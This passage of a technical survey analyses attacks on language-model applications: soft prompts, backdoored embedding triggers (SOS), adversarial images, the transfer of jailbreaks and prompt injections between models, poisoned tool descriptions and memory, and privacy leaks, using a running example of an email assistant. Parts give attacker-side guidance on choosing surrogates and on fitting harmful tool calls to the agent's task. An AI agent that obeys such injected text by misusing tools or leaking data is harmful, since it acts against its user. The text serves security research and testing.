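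vLLM warns operators to enable the option only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program. Soft prompts are a further reason. A detector that reads text would have nothing to scan, and converting the vectors to their nearest tokens would not necessarily help. With PEO, the detector would see only the original request.

The same entry point has had a conventional software bug in the code that loads the vectors, unrelated to the model's behaviour. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, malicious embedding files could crash vLLM from version 0.10.2 until the fix in 0.11.1, and might have let an attacker run code on the server.

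An attacker can also put a soft prompt inside the model itself. In *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (Yang, Backes and colleagues, 2024), the attacker downloads an open model, optimises one or more vectors, stores them in the model's embedding table as the embeddings of chosen tokens, and publishes the altered model. Anyone who then types those tokens inserts the soft prompt. The rest of the model is unchanged, so it behaves normally until those tokens appear.

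SOS makes a soft prompt usable by an attacker with text-only access. If Dana's company installed a model with an SOS trigger, the printing firm would only need to know the trigger and put it in an email. In the experiments, one trigger, optimised on ten examples, made Vicuna-7B output a chosen sentence exactly in 999 of 1,000 cases. With another trigger, the same model refused only 4 of 100 harmful questions. A third made Mistral reveal its exact system prompt in 98 of 100 cases.

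The attack depends on companies installing models from strangers, which was common enough at the time. One user's compressed version of Llama-2 had 248,317 downloads in March 2024, compared with about 1.4 million for the original. Comparing a model file with the official release would expose a changed embedding, but this would be harder for a compressed version, which differs from the original everywhere. A file containing only a soft prompt could carry the same attack if an application loaded it from an untrusted source, but the SOS experiments don't show this because they altered model files.

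### Images and audio as continuous inputs

Images offer the most practical route, because many applications accept them from anyone. A separate network, the image encoder, turns the picture into vectors that the language model processes along with the text. Each pixel's colour values can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker with the weights can use gradients computed back through the encoder to adjust them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable numbers, more than the soft prompt of 20 vectors has. The result is an ordinary image file that the printing firm could attach to an invoice.

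Schwinn and colleagues summarise a 2023 study by Carlini and others, which found that models with image input were vulnerable through the image encoder, while attacking the language model through text was difficult. Zou and colleagues add that in earlier attacks on such models, targeting only the first token of the reply was often enough. Text attacks usually need a longer target.

An image gives the attacker less control than a true soft prompt. The attacker can only use vectors that the encoder can produce from an image, and the application may shrink or compress the image first, which could destroy a finely tuned pattern. The attacker also needs the weights of the target or a close substitute, and an image tuned on one model may not work on another.

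Audio should be open to the same kind of attack, because a recording is also a long list of numbers that someone can adjust slightly. The evidence about servers is thinner here, since it comes from a reply on vLLM's forum, *How does vllm process multimodal embedding requests*. According to the reply, users can supply ready-made image, video or audio embeddings, which would let an attacker bypass the encoder.

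### The dispute over soft-prompt tests

Schwinn and colleagues put no limit on the attacker's vectors because they wanted to measure a model's worst-case behavior. This is a realistic test for open-weight models, since anyone with a copy can input any vectors they choose. They also recommend using soft prompts to examine a model before release, for instance to check whether unlearning has removed the information it targeted.

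Most attackers of commercial applications can't do this. Yang, Zeng and colleagues assume that attackers of application platforms have only the public interface, and Limbach and colleagues object that white-box attacks don't apply to the closed models that people use most. A soft prompt may put the model into a state that no text could produce, so its success doesn't show that a user could do the same by typing. If unrestricted soft prompts beat all the defences being compared, as *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reports, the test also can't show which defence is better.

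In principle, a soft prompt attack's failure would be more informative than its success. The embeddings of any string of L tokens form a soft prompt of L vectors, so the lowest loss that soft prompts of that length can reach is at most the lowest loss for text. If no soft prompt of L vectors could produce a given reply, no string of L tokens could either.

In practice, the search may miss the best soft prompt. In Dubey and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B complied with 99% of requests without any attack but only 70% with a soft prompt. A tester who saw only the second figure would underestimate the danger.

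*Depth Charge* (2026) is more hopeful about defences, arguing that attacks on embeddings are fragile against safety training that reaches the same level. It bases this on an earlier finding that strengthening one direction in a model's activations makes the model refuse. But that finding doesn't cover an attacker who searches for new vectors after the defence is in place. The near-total attack success in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* is more direct evidence, and it suggests that these attacks are not so fragile.

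The best argument for soft prompts comes from training. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it and adjusts the weights θ to resist each attack:

min over θ of E[ max over small δ of loss(θ, x + δ) ]

Here δ is the attacker's change to the model's vectors, and the loss is high when the model fails to refuse a harmful request. *Continuous adversarial training* applies δ to the input embeddings, and *latent adversarial training* applies it to activations in the model's inner layers. Both methods need a new attack for every training example. A few gradient steps can produce one, while a full GCG run would take thousands of trials.

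Nasr and colleagues point out that in research on images, only training that optimised the attack inside the training loop gave meaningful robustness. The protection covered only the kinds of attack used in training. Some of this robustness carries over to text. Limbach and colleagues' attack succeeded less often against Llama-3-8B after latent or continuous adversarial training, but the attack still broke more than half of the 60 behaviours it had trained on. Circuit Breakers gave almost as much protection as the adversarial training.

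## Attacks transferred from other models

An attack transfers if someone develops it against one system and it also works against another. Transfer is the main option for attackers who get no feedback from the target, such as the printing firm. Attackers who do get feedback can use transfer to send fewer queries to the live system.

### What carries over and how to count it

In the simplest kind of transfer, the attacker sends a fixed string to the new target unchanged. A trained attacker model, such as IHO's, instead uses what it learned on other targets to write new text for the new one. A strategy, such as presenting the malicious step as a prerequisite, can transfer even if none of the original wording is kept. An attack can also transfer between applications built on the same model, for instance from an email assistant to a coding agent with a different system prompt. Evidence about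 one of these kinds of transfer is weak evidence about the others.

Suppose the printing firm writes 1,000 passages. On its surrogate, 200 of them trigger the blank test message, and 40 of those 200 also work on Dana's assistant. The transfer rate, which is the share of surrogate successes that also work on the assistant, is 40/200, or 20%. The yield, which is the share of all passages that work on both, is 40/1,000, or 4%. A researcher could truthfully report either figure as the attack's success rate.

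To find out whether the surrogate helped, a tester also has to try unscreened passages. If 60 of the 1,000 would work on Dana's assistant, an unscreened passage has a 6% chance of working, compared with 20% for a screened one. If 200 would work, both have a 20% chance and the screening made no difference.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for both new and transferred attacks. In a public contest, 464 people attacked agents based on 13 models. Most scenarios required the injected text to trigger a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models, and success rates ranged from 2.5% on Opus to 53% on Qwen3 VL. The rerun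 rates are mostly much higher because every attack in that set had already worked on at least one model.

Even the 2.5% rate overstates transfer to Opus, because the set included 44 attacks that participants had found on Opus itself. At least half of these worked again. Without the 44, the rate would be at most about 1.7%.

The reruns also give a baseline for comparison. Models choose words partly at random, so an attack may fail the second time even on the model where it first succeeded. If it works again on that model only half the time, a 45% success rate on another model means it is nearly as effective there.

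### The claim that GCG strings transfer

Interest in transfer came from research on image classifiers, where an image altered to fool one classifier often fooled others, so an attacker could compute the image on their own model. Zou and colleagues tuned GCG strings on several open models at once and reported that the strings transferred to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models. This result led to a belief that a string tuned on one model could jailbreak almost any other.

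Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested on 13 open models whether attack strings transfer from the models they were tuned on. They used three combinations of surrogate models from the original work, all drawn from the Vicuna and Guanaco models, and tuned three strings on each combination with 25 harmful requests. For each target, they counted how many more requests drew a harmful reply with the string than without it. The subtraction matters because some models comply without an attack. Without one, Koala-7B gave harmful replies to 32% of the requests in one benchmark.

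Some strings affected MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but the average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one of the Starling models. Developers had trained these last three models for safety with preference data, which ranks better answers above worse ones. Vicuna was trained only to imitate example answers, and Meade and colleagues found that models trained this way were much easier to attack.

The researchers then tuned strings on six preference-trained models, singly and in pairs, in case these made better surrogates. The strings still didn't transfer consistently. Strings tuned on Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa, although the two models belong to the same family. But many of the strings barely worked even on their own surrogates. Those tuned on Llama-2-13B raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of four percentage points. The experiment is good evidence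 that GCG works poorly on preference-trained models, but it can't show whether a string that worked well on its surrogate would have transferred.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable strings, not that such strings are impossible. Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups judged replies, since Zou and colleagues searched them for refusal phrases and Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard.

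The early results on image classifiers don't establish whether altered images transfer between today's chat models. Some agents in Dziemian and colleagues' contest viewed web pages as screenshots, so they received injected text as part of an image. But that text was ordinary writing, so its transfer between models doesn't show whether finely tuned pixel changes would also transfer.

### Tuning readable text on a surrogate

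GCG's strings are mostly gibberish, and readable text seems to transfer better to other models. For their work on activation-guided sampling, Li and colleagues started with injections that people had written for an online game. They split these into openings, core instructions and endings, which they could recombine. They tested the 87 core instructions on a surrogate model, Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the 35 that worked best.

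Next, they trained a small classifier on the surrogate's activations to tell successful prompts from failed ones. From its outputs they computed an energy score E, which should be low for promising prompts. The attack then picks one token at a time, and a small language model called BERT suggests a replacement. If BERT considers the old and new tokens equally likely, the probability of accepting the change is

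min(1, exp(E_old − E_new))

The search always accepts a change that lowers the energy. It also accepts a change that raises the energy by 0.5 about 61% of the time, which helps it escape dead ends.

The table shows success rates for this method, its untuned starting prompts, GCG, and a separate set of prompts written by human experts. Both this method and GCG used Qwen2.5-7B as the surrogate.

| Target | Starting prompts | After tuning | GCG | Human experts |
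|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (surrogate) | 58.0% | 71.6% | 58.7% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.6% | 64.8% | 20.7% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4% | 44.0% | 6.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.2% | 23.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Average without the surrogate | 41.3% | 44.1% | 8.4% | 27.9% |

The paper's headline average of 49.6% includes the surrogate. Without the surrogate, the average is 44.1%, only 2.8 percentage points above that of the starting prompts. Tuning added 13.6 points on the surrogate and nothing on GPT-4o mini, so most of the gain was specific to the surrogate. Screening the core instructions had already improved the starting prompts, and may have helped more than tuning did.

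Tuning looked better on two tasks that the classifier hadn't trained on, where it raised the average on the other four models from 19.7% to 36.1%. The human experts' prompts averaged 31.5%. Two tasks are too few to show how far this gain would extend.

### Attacker models on unfamiliar targets

A trained attacker can write many different prompts for a new target, so its success doesn't depend on a single prompt transferring. Limbach and colleagues trained versions of IHO on different models and tried each version on the others, using harmful behaviours it had not been trained on. Transfer was strong between models of similar robustness. An attacker trained on a weak model did poorly against a strong one, and an attacker trained on a strong model was also less effective against a weak one. They suggest that the second attacker writes prompts suited to stronger defences than the weak model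 has.

The 92.5% success rate against GLM-5.3-Flash came from an attacker trained on Qwen2.5-32B. An attacker trained on GLM itself reached 85%. Judging by the percentages, the test probably used the 40 new behaviours, which would make the difference only three behaviours. Limbach and colleagues suspect that training on Qwen worked better because attacks on it succeeded more often, giving the attacker more successful examples to learn from.

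Each attacker had 128 attempts per behaviour, so individual prompts may have transferred much less than 92.5% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of working, 128 attempts would succeed on about 92.5% of behaviours. Someone with an account could make that many attempts, but Dana would probably notice 128 strange emails from her printing firm.

Training a model to write the attacks isn't enough to make them transfer. AmpleGCG, an earlier attacker model, learned to produce GCG-style strings from a fixed set of source models. In the same paper's tests, which allowed 512 attempts at each of 60 behaviours, it succeeded on 23% of the behaviours against Qwen2.5-7B and 2% against Llama-3-8B. It failed on all 60 against every target with an added defence.

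### Email attacks in new settings

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to attack an assistant much like Dana's. Participants wrote emails intended to make the assistant send a particular message, and they submitted 208,095 different prompts over two phases. They knew which defences they faced and learned which steps of an attack had worked, but they never saw the assistant's output. In the main phase, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded, which required reaching the model, evading the defences and triggering the email tool with the right arguments.

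The researchers first attacked Phi-3 and GPT-4o mini, and later replayed attacks unchanged on other models. The replayed attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 32% on Meta SecAlign and 22.8% on GPT-5 with high reasoning. Meta had trained SecAlign to resist prompt injection, and attacks in earlier benchmarks had succeeded against it less than 5% of the time. A replayed attack counted as successful if it caused an unauthorised tool call, whether or not it would have evaded a detector, so these rates measure transfer to a model rather than to a complete defended application.

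Abdelnabi and colleagues also moved the attacks to a new application, in which GPT-4o acted as a coding agent and analysed a data file containing the emails. The model, the attack text, the attack's goal and the agent's ability to send email all stayed the same, but the change of setting reduced the success rate by about a third, from 58% to 37%.

Changing the goal required new wording, so a language model paraphrased successful attacks to target either a file upload or the deletion of a calendar entry. On GPT-4o, the file upload attacks succeeded 28% of the time and the calendar attacks 45%. The two goals involve different tools and paraphrases, so the gap doesn't show whether the tool or the wording was harder to transfer.

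In a final experiment, the researchers reused only the strategies behind successful attacks. GPT-5.4 sorted these attacks into 12 families, such as false authority and forged summaries, and wrote 500 new prompts based on the families. Of these prompts, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini (18%) and 10 on GPT-5.2 (2%). The percentages cover every prompt generated, since nobody had screened the prompts on a surrogate or revised those that failed. They can't be compared directly with the 37%, which came from different attacks on an older model. Even at 2%, an attacker who could generate and test prompts cheaply would have ten working examples to build on.

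### From stronger models to weaker ones

In the agent contests, attacks found on robust models transferred to weaker ones much more often than the reverse. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, the 44 attacks found on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. The researchers published 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't transferred to any closed model.

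*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the same pattern in an earlier contest, which involved about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. Attacks on the more robust models generally transferred best, and models from the same provider tended to share weaknesses. The organisers selected 4,700 attacks and also tried them on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the contest. With up to ten attempts per goal, the attacks achieved nearly every goal on most of the models tested, so even models that no participant had attacked were vulnerable.

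One explanation is that a robust model blocks simple tricks, so the attacks that beat it exploit more general weaknesses. But contest data can't show whether this is the cause. Participants could switch between models and adapt an attack to each one, and an attack that beat Opus may already have beaten several others. Success was also concentrated among a few people. In Dziemian and colleagues' data, one participant supplied all 63 attacks in a group built on a template that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. Minor variations of the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

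The pattern was less consistent for newer defences. In the second phase of LLMail-Inject, participants attacked an improved text classifier. When Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the older classifier on those attacks, it caught 42.5% of them, compared with 60.4% of first-phase attacks. But the original version of TaskTracker, a detector that reads a model's activations, caught 89.6% of the second-phase attacks, up from 76.1% of first-phase attacks. An attack that beats a stronger version of one detector may therefore be easier for another kind of detector to catch.

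Most of the models in these contests now have successors. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed ran again several times in 2026, most recently in August. The exact transfer rates will have changed, but testers can repeat the comparison by recording which model each attack first succeeded against.

### Why attacks transfer

If shared training data causes transfer, attacks should transfer between models trained on the same data even when the underlying models differ. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this directly in *ThinkTrap*. Their attack makes a model write extremely long answers to tie up the provider's hardware. They tuned prompts on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on output from its reasoning model, R1. They then sent the same prompts to three groups of models.

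Other Llama-based models always stopped before 800 tokens, despite their common ancestry. Unrelated models, including Gemini 2.0 and Kimi v2, mostly did the same. R1 and the Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the same data often passed 4,096 tokens. This pattern supports the shared-data explanation, but R1's training examples contain long reasoning, so models trained on them may simply write longer answers to almost any prompt. A stronger test would compare each model's output length with its usual length.

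Shared data may also explain why GCG strings from Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5, since Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Shared data would not explain why strings failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2, unless GCG had failed to find strong strings.

Another explanation is that models represent text in similar ways, so a jailbreak that works on one also works on another. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested this on 20 open-weight models. For each of 10,000 ordinary prompts, it found the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly, then measured how similar two models were by how many of these neighbours they shared. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted whether it would work on the other. No pair of very similar models had low transferability.

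Similarity between models can't fully explain transfer, because it is the same in both directions, yet attacks transferred readily from Opus to Qwen and not at all from Qwen to Opus. The paper found that the strength of the attack also matters, and some strong jailbreaks transferred well even between dissimilar models. The main chart averages the two directions for each pair, which would hide any difference between them.

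A third possibility is that models are vulnerable to the same kinds of persuasion. Developers train them all to follow instructions and complete the user's task, so an email that makes a malicious step look like part of that task could work on many of them. If so, readable attacks should transfer better than gibberish and still work when paraphrased. The results for activation-guided sampling and LLMail-Inject fit both predictions. But the human experts' prompts worked 73.4% of the time on Qwen2.5 and never on GPT-4o mini, perhaps because its developer had trained it against well-known tricks.

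These explanations overlap, since models trained on the same examples may develop similar representations and be vulnerable to the same pretexts. Shared data and representations are probably the better explanation when the attack is a finely tuned string, and persuasion when it is an email that a person could have written.

### From a transferred attack to an adapted one

When choosing a surrogate, an attacker should first look for a model with the same fine-tuning history as the target, because a shared family name doesn't guarantee that attacks will transfer. The next best choice is a model of similar robustness. The easiest model to attack may be a poor surrogate, since the target may not share its weaknesses. But an attacker model that learns from its successes may need an easier surrogate to learn anything, as the result on GLM suggests.

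Testing several surrogates is sensible because the best one isn't always obvious. When Li and colleagues tuned prompts on Llama-3.1 as the surrogate, the prompts succeeded 36.8% of the time on Llama-3.1 itself and 73.2% of the time on Qwen2.5.

The attacker can then try the transferred attacks first on the live target. With the 20% transfer rate from the earlier example, ten screened passages have an 89% chance of including at least one that works on Dana's assistant, compared with 46% for ten unscreened passages. Both figures assume the passages succeed or fail independently, so the attacker should choose ten different approaches rather than ten wordings of the same one.

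From there, the attacker goes back to proposing, scoring and selecting. Sometimes only the format needs to change, as may be the case for an attack that imitates a model's private reasoning. This strategy had the highest success rate in Dziemian and colleagues' contest but did slightly worse than several others in the reruns, possibly because reasoning formats differ between models.

In the contest, successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply at about the time participants discovered templates that worked on many models. Participants had feedback from each new model, so their later successes combined transfer with adaptation.

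Sending Dana's assistant a set of transferred attacks and stopping when they fail is only a static test. If testers go on to adapt the attacks, they should record how many live queries they saved compared with starting from scratch, because a real attacker would save them too.

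## Attacks that make an application misuse its tools

Dana's assistant becomes a confused deputy when the printing firm's email gets it to use access the firm doesn't have, such as the ability to open her files or send mail from her account.

### The original confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells the story behind the name. In the late 1970s, the company Tymshare rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it recorded usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

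In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters". It had the company's authority to write statistics and the customer's authority to write debugging output, but no way to specify which authority it was using. The code that wrote the output had been correct until the company gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without access to the billing file could not choose it as the output file.

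*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for AI agents too, but they are harder to apply to Dana's assistant than to Tymshare's compiler. The compiler received the file name separately, as part of the customer's command, so its programmers knew who had supplied it. The assistant's model takes in Dana's request and the firm's email as one sequence and then generates the recipient's address, so ordinary code can't easily determine whether the address reflects Dana's wishes or the firm's.

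### Jailbreaks, software flaws and honest mistakes

Tool misuse does harm through the application's actions, whereas a jailbreak usually does harm through the text the model writes. Tool misuse also differs from an ordinary software flaw, such as the vLLM bug that let malicious files crash the server, because all the code may work as its developers intended. The mail tool receives a valid address and sends the message, so there is nothing in it to patch. Some cases are both. A company that lets anyone on its network give orders to an agent holding Dana's credentials has made a conventional access-control error and also created a confused deputy.

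An agent can also make a harmful tool call by mistake. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to send a confidential invoice to accounts, and it picks an outside bookkeeper called Accounts Ltd from her contacts. The damage is the same as in a successful attack, but nobody induced the call. If the bookkeeper had chosen that name to attract other companies' mail, this would be an attack, even though the assistant's log might look the same.

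A tester who planted the text can separate its effect from the assistant's ordinary mistakes by running the same task without it. If the assistant misdirects the invoice in 2% of runs without the planted text and 10% of runs with it, the text accounts for about eight percentage points. A rule that blocks mail to outside addresses would prevent the harm from either cause.

### From a retrieved email to a sent message

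Suppose the printing firm wants the assistant to send a blank test message to an outside address. Five things have to happen:

1. The assistant retrieves the firm's email while working for Dana.
2. The model reads the injected text, which requires that no detector blocks it first.
3. The model follows the text instead of treating it as information.
4. The model generates a call to a tool it may use, with the attacker's address as an argument.
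5. The call takes effect, which requires that no permission check stops it and that Dana approves it if asked.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the attacker multiplies the success rate of each step among the attempts that got that far. If the model reads the text in 50% of tasks, follows it in 20% of those cases, and then produces a call that takes effect in 30% of the remaining cases, the whole attack succeeds in

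0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03

or 3% of tasks.

Adapting the wording mainly raises the chance that the model follows the text. If that chance rises from 20% to 60%, the whole attack succeeds 9% of the time. Perfect wording would raise this to only 15%, because the other steps can still fail. A permission check acts on the last step. If it blocks nine-tenths of the calls that would have taken effect, that step's success rate falls from 30% to 3%, and the original attack succeeds 0.3% of the time. Perfect wording would then raise the total to only 1.5%, unless the attacker finds a harmful call that the check allows.

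*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) suggests how much wording alone can raise an attack's success rate. Its attack, SAVOR, learns general strategies from successes and failures in practice environments and needs only one attempt at the real target. Without the learned strategies, the success rate of attacks through the same entry point was 23.1 percentage points lower on one benchmark and 28.6 lower on another.

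Published success rates often cover only part of the chain. Many tests put the injected text where the agent is certain to read it. In the example above, such a test would give 6% rather than 3%. Others stop when the model generates the call, before any permission check. The LLMail-Inject contest covered more of the chain because attacks also had to evade the defences.

An attacker may also want Dana's task to succeed so that she doesn't notice the attack. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, adapted AutoDojo to rank candidate injections first by whether the agent completed the user's task and then by whether the attack worked.

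### Four ways in

The printing firm's email is returned content, which is material a tool fetches during a task. Web pages, shared files and search results are other examples. The attacker has to get the agent to retrieve the right item, which may take some luck.

The application usually gives the model each tool's name, description and arguments before the model makes any call, because the model uses them to decide what to call. A malicious description can therefore affect a task from the start, without first being retrieved. According to *APEX*, it can also change calls to other tools even if the agent never calls the malicious one. For example, a currency converter's description might claim that every invoice must also go to an archive address, and the assistant would then send invoices there with its ordinary mail tool.

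Attackers can optimise tool descriptions with the same loop they use for emails. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) describes ToolHijacker, in which an attacking model rewrites a tool's description, receives a count of the test questions that led the target model to select the tool, and revises the text. ToolTweak, which *Decision Hijacking* (2026) summarises, also changes the tool's name. If Dana asks for a currency conversion, the assistant might use the attacker's converter instead of the company's own. The assistant breaks no rule by choosing it, but the attacker's tool receives whatever the assistant sends.

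*ContextLeak* (2026) uses that opportunity to steal information. It trains an attacking model to write names and descriptions that make a tool look like the safest default for almost any request. The same text leads the agent to include its context, such as the user's prompt or the list of other tools, in the tool's arguments, which the attacker then records.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, makes it easier for outsiders to supply tools. Each provider runs a server that sends tool descriptions to the application and carries out the calls. *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three popular catalogues listed over 7,000, 13,000 and 5,000 servers in June 2025. It also points out that users often see a shortened description while the model receives the full text.

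A server can also become malicious after the user has installed it. MCP lets an operator change a tool's description later, and some common launch commands download the server again each time it runs. A review at installation may therefore cover a version that the user no longer has.

If an agent saves notes between sessions, an attacker who gets text into those notes once may affect many later tasks, even after Dana has deleted the original email. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on two such attacks. AgentPoison plants malicious examples that the agent retrieves when it receives a particular kind of query, and Sleeper Attack leaves text dormant in memory until a later query activates it.

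### Choosing a harmful tool that fits the task

*AdapTools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasoning of models such as Qwen3-8B to find out why existing injections failed. The models often rejected the injected text as dangerous or as a distraction, or because the requested action was unrelated to the user's task.

AdapTools deals with the mismatch by choosing a harmful tool that resembles the agent's likely next step. It estimates that step from records of harmless tasks:

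P(next tool is j, given last tool i) = (times j followed i) / (times any tool followed i)

Suppose the assistant has just opened an invoice, and that in 100 earlier tasks this step led to sending an email 60 times, setting a reminder 25 times and searching files 15 times. AdapTools predicts that the assistant will send an email next, then picks the most similar tool from a list of high-risk tools. That might be a tool that forwards messages outside the company, while a tool that deletes files would look out of place. The attacker has to know which tool the assistant used last. Someone running one of its MCP servers might know this, but the printing firm wouldn't.

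An attacking model writes the wording using a library of strategies. When an attempt fails during practice, another model uses the agent's reasoning to work out why it refused, then revises the strategy. The practice success rate rose from about 35% with one round to over 80% with more, and the researchers chose to use five. They then merged similar strategies into more general ones if the success rate didn't fall too far.

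The researchers drew their tests from a set of 3,691 tasks and 277 high-risk tools. The table compares AdapTools with AutoHijacker, the strongest of four earlier attacks. An attack succeeded if the agent called the attacker's chosen tool. The MELON defence runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls, and the detector is a classifier that scans tool results.

| Model | AutoHijacker | AdapTools | AdapTools against MELON | AdapTools against detector |
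|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 26.1% | 13.3% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.3% | 20.3% | 6.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.4% | 35.4% | 18.5% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 60.6% | 33.7% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.6% | 44.4% | 23.0% | 26.7% |
| Mistral-8B | 47.4% | 69.3% | 36.4% | 41.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the wording. Without the tool selection step, AdapTools still succeeded 21.4% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 52.7% on Qwen3-8B, so choosing the tool added 4.7 and 7.9 percentage points. The comparison with AutoHijacker is less certain, because its code isn't public and Wang and colleagues had to rebuild it.

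These rates apply to an attacker who will accept any harmful action. An attacker who wants Dana's contract can't switch to whichever tool fits her task, so they would probably succeed less often. But the strategies came from studying agents' refusals rather than the detectors' decisions. An attack fitted to a particular detector could do better, as Nasr and colleagues' results against MELON suggest.

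AdapTools also shows why permission checks need to be fairly precise. If Dana's task requires the assistant to send an email, the company can't disable the mail tool, so the check has to consider who will receive the message.

### Tool poisoning that lasts through a long task

Many tests of poisoned descriptions involve a single decision, while a real agent may call tools dozens of times. *SEAL* first tested a malicious tool disguised as a translation aid, with instructions in its description to call it whenever retrieved text contained a certain corrupted passage. Zhou and colleagues placed that passage at different points in a 20-round task and ran each version 20 times. Qwen2.5-7B ignored the instructions from the start. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B sometimes followed them in early rounds but almost never in later ones.

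The agent seemed to lose track of the instruction as its context grew. To test this, the researchers started the model's reasoning with a short phrase that mentioned the corrupted text. Qwen2.5-7B then called the malicious tool about 90% of the time in every round. The instruction had always been in its context, but the model acted on it reliably only when its reasoning mentioned the corrupted text.

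A real attacker can't write the start of the model's reasoning, so SEAL searches for text that makes the model produce such a phrase itself. It uses gradients, much as GCG does, to tune a separate string for each of many simulated contexts, then combines these into one string that works across all of them. In one version, the attacker plants the string in outside content. In the other, the string is part of the tool description, which presents the tool as a way to resolve contradictions between sources.

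The researchers call an attack ε-persistent if, in every round t where its trigger condition holds,

P(agent calls the malicious tool in round t) ≥ ε

This is a worst-case measure, but their main results are averages over rounds. An attack that always works in six of seven rounds and never in the other has an average success rate of 86%, but its ε is zero.

The main tests covered seven scenarios with a total of 52 possible trigger positions. On Qwen2.5-7B, the simple poisoned description worked at 4 positions (8%), and the version of SEAL with planted content worked at 39 (75%). On Llama-3.1-8B, the simple attack worked at 38 (73%), and SEAL raised this to 47 (90%). Loss of persistence was therefore a severe problem for the attacker on Qwen but a modest one on Llama.

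The researchers had tuned the strings on these same two models, so the figures give little evidence of how well the attack works when an attacker can't tune on the target model. They report that strings also worked on models they hadn't used for tuning, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and that the version with planted content transferred better. In another test, GPT-4o inspected tool descriptions before an agent could use the tools. It caught several cruder attacks but missed both versions of SEAL, whose instructions resemble ordinary advice on handling errors.

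### Leaks through permitted calls

Checking the tool and the recipient may not be enough, because the assistant can send a legitimate recipient too much information. Dana's assistant may need her home address to arrange a delivery, but that doesn't permit it to put the address in a support request. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu et al., 2026) distinguishes access to information from authorisation to disclose it. That authorisation depends on the information, its source, the purpose, the recipient and the field the information would go into, whereas an ordinary tool permission covers only whether the agent may call the tool.

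The attack leaves the user's task and the choice of tool unchanged. A memo in the agent's context claims that certain personal details are required, for instance for an audit. The agent already has these details, so it can leak them without opening any file.

In the experiment, five models prepared a product offer for invented customers. Each customer had an age, gender, income bracket and occupation, which the model was not authorised to disclose. The researchers combined six levels of pressure, from no memo to a claimed override by a compliance lead, with four levels of privacy instruction. Each model completed 24 sessions. A session counted as a leak if any of the four details appeared in the arguments. The table gives the number of leaks out of six sessions.

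| Model | No privacy instruction | General advice to share little | Explicit ban on the four details | Ban that overrides memos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All models | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 8 of 30 |

Half of the 120 sessions leaked details, disclosing 3.25 of the four on average. Stronger instructions reduced leakage overall, but their effect varied greatly between models. Each cell had only six sessions, so small differences are weak evidence.

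Haiku's low numbers warrant particular caution because the software could check for leaks only in the 14 of 24 replies from which it recovered usable arguments. It found leaks in 5, which is 21% of all Haiku's sessions but 36% of those it could check.

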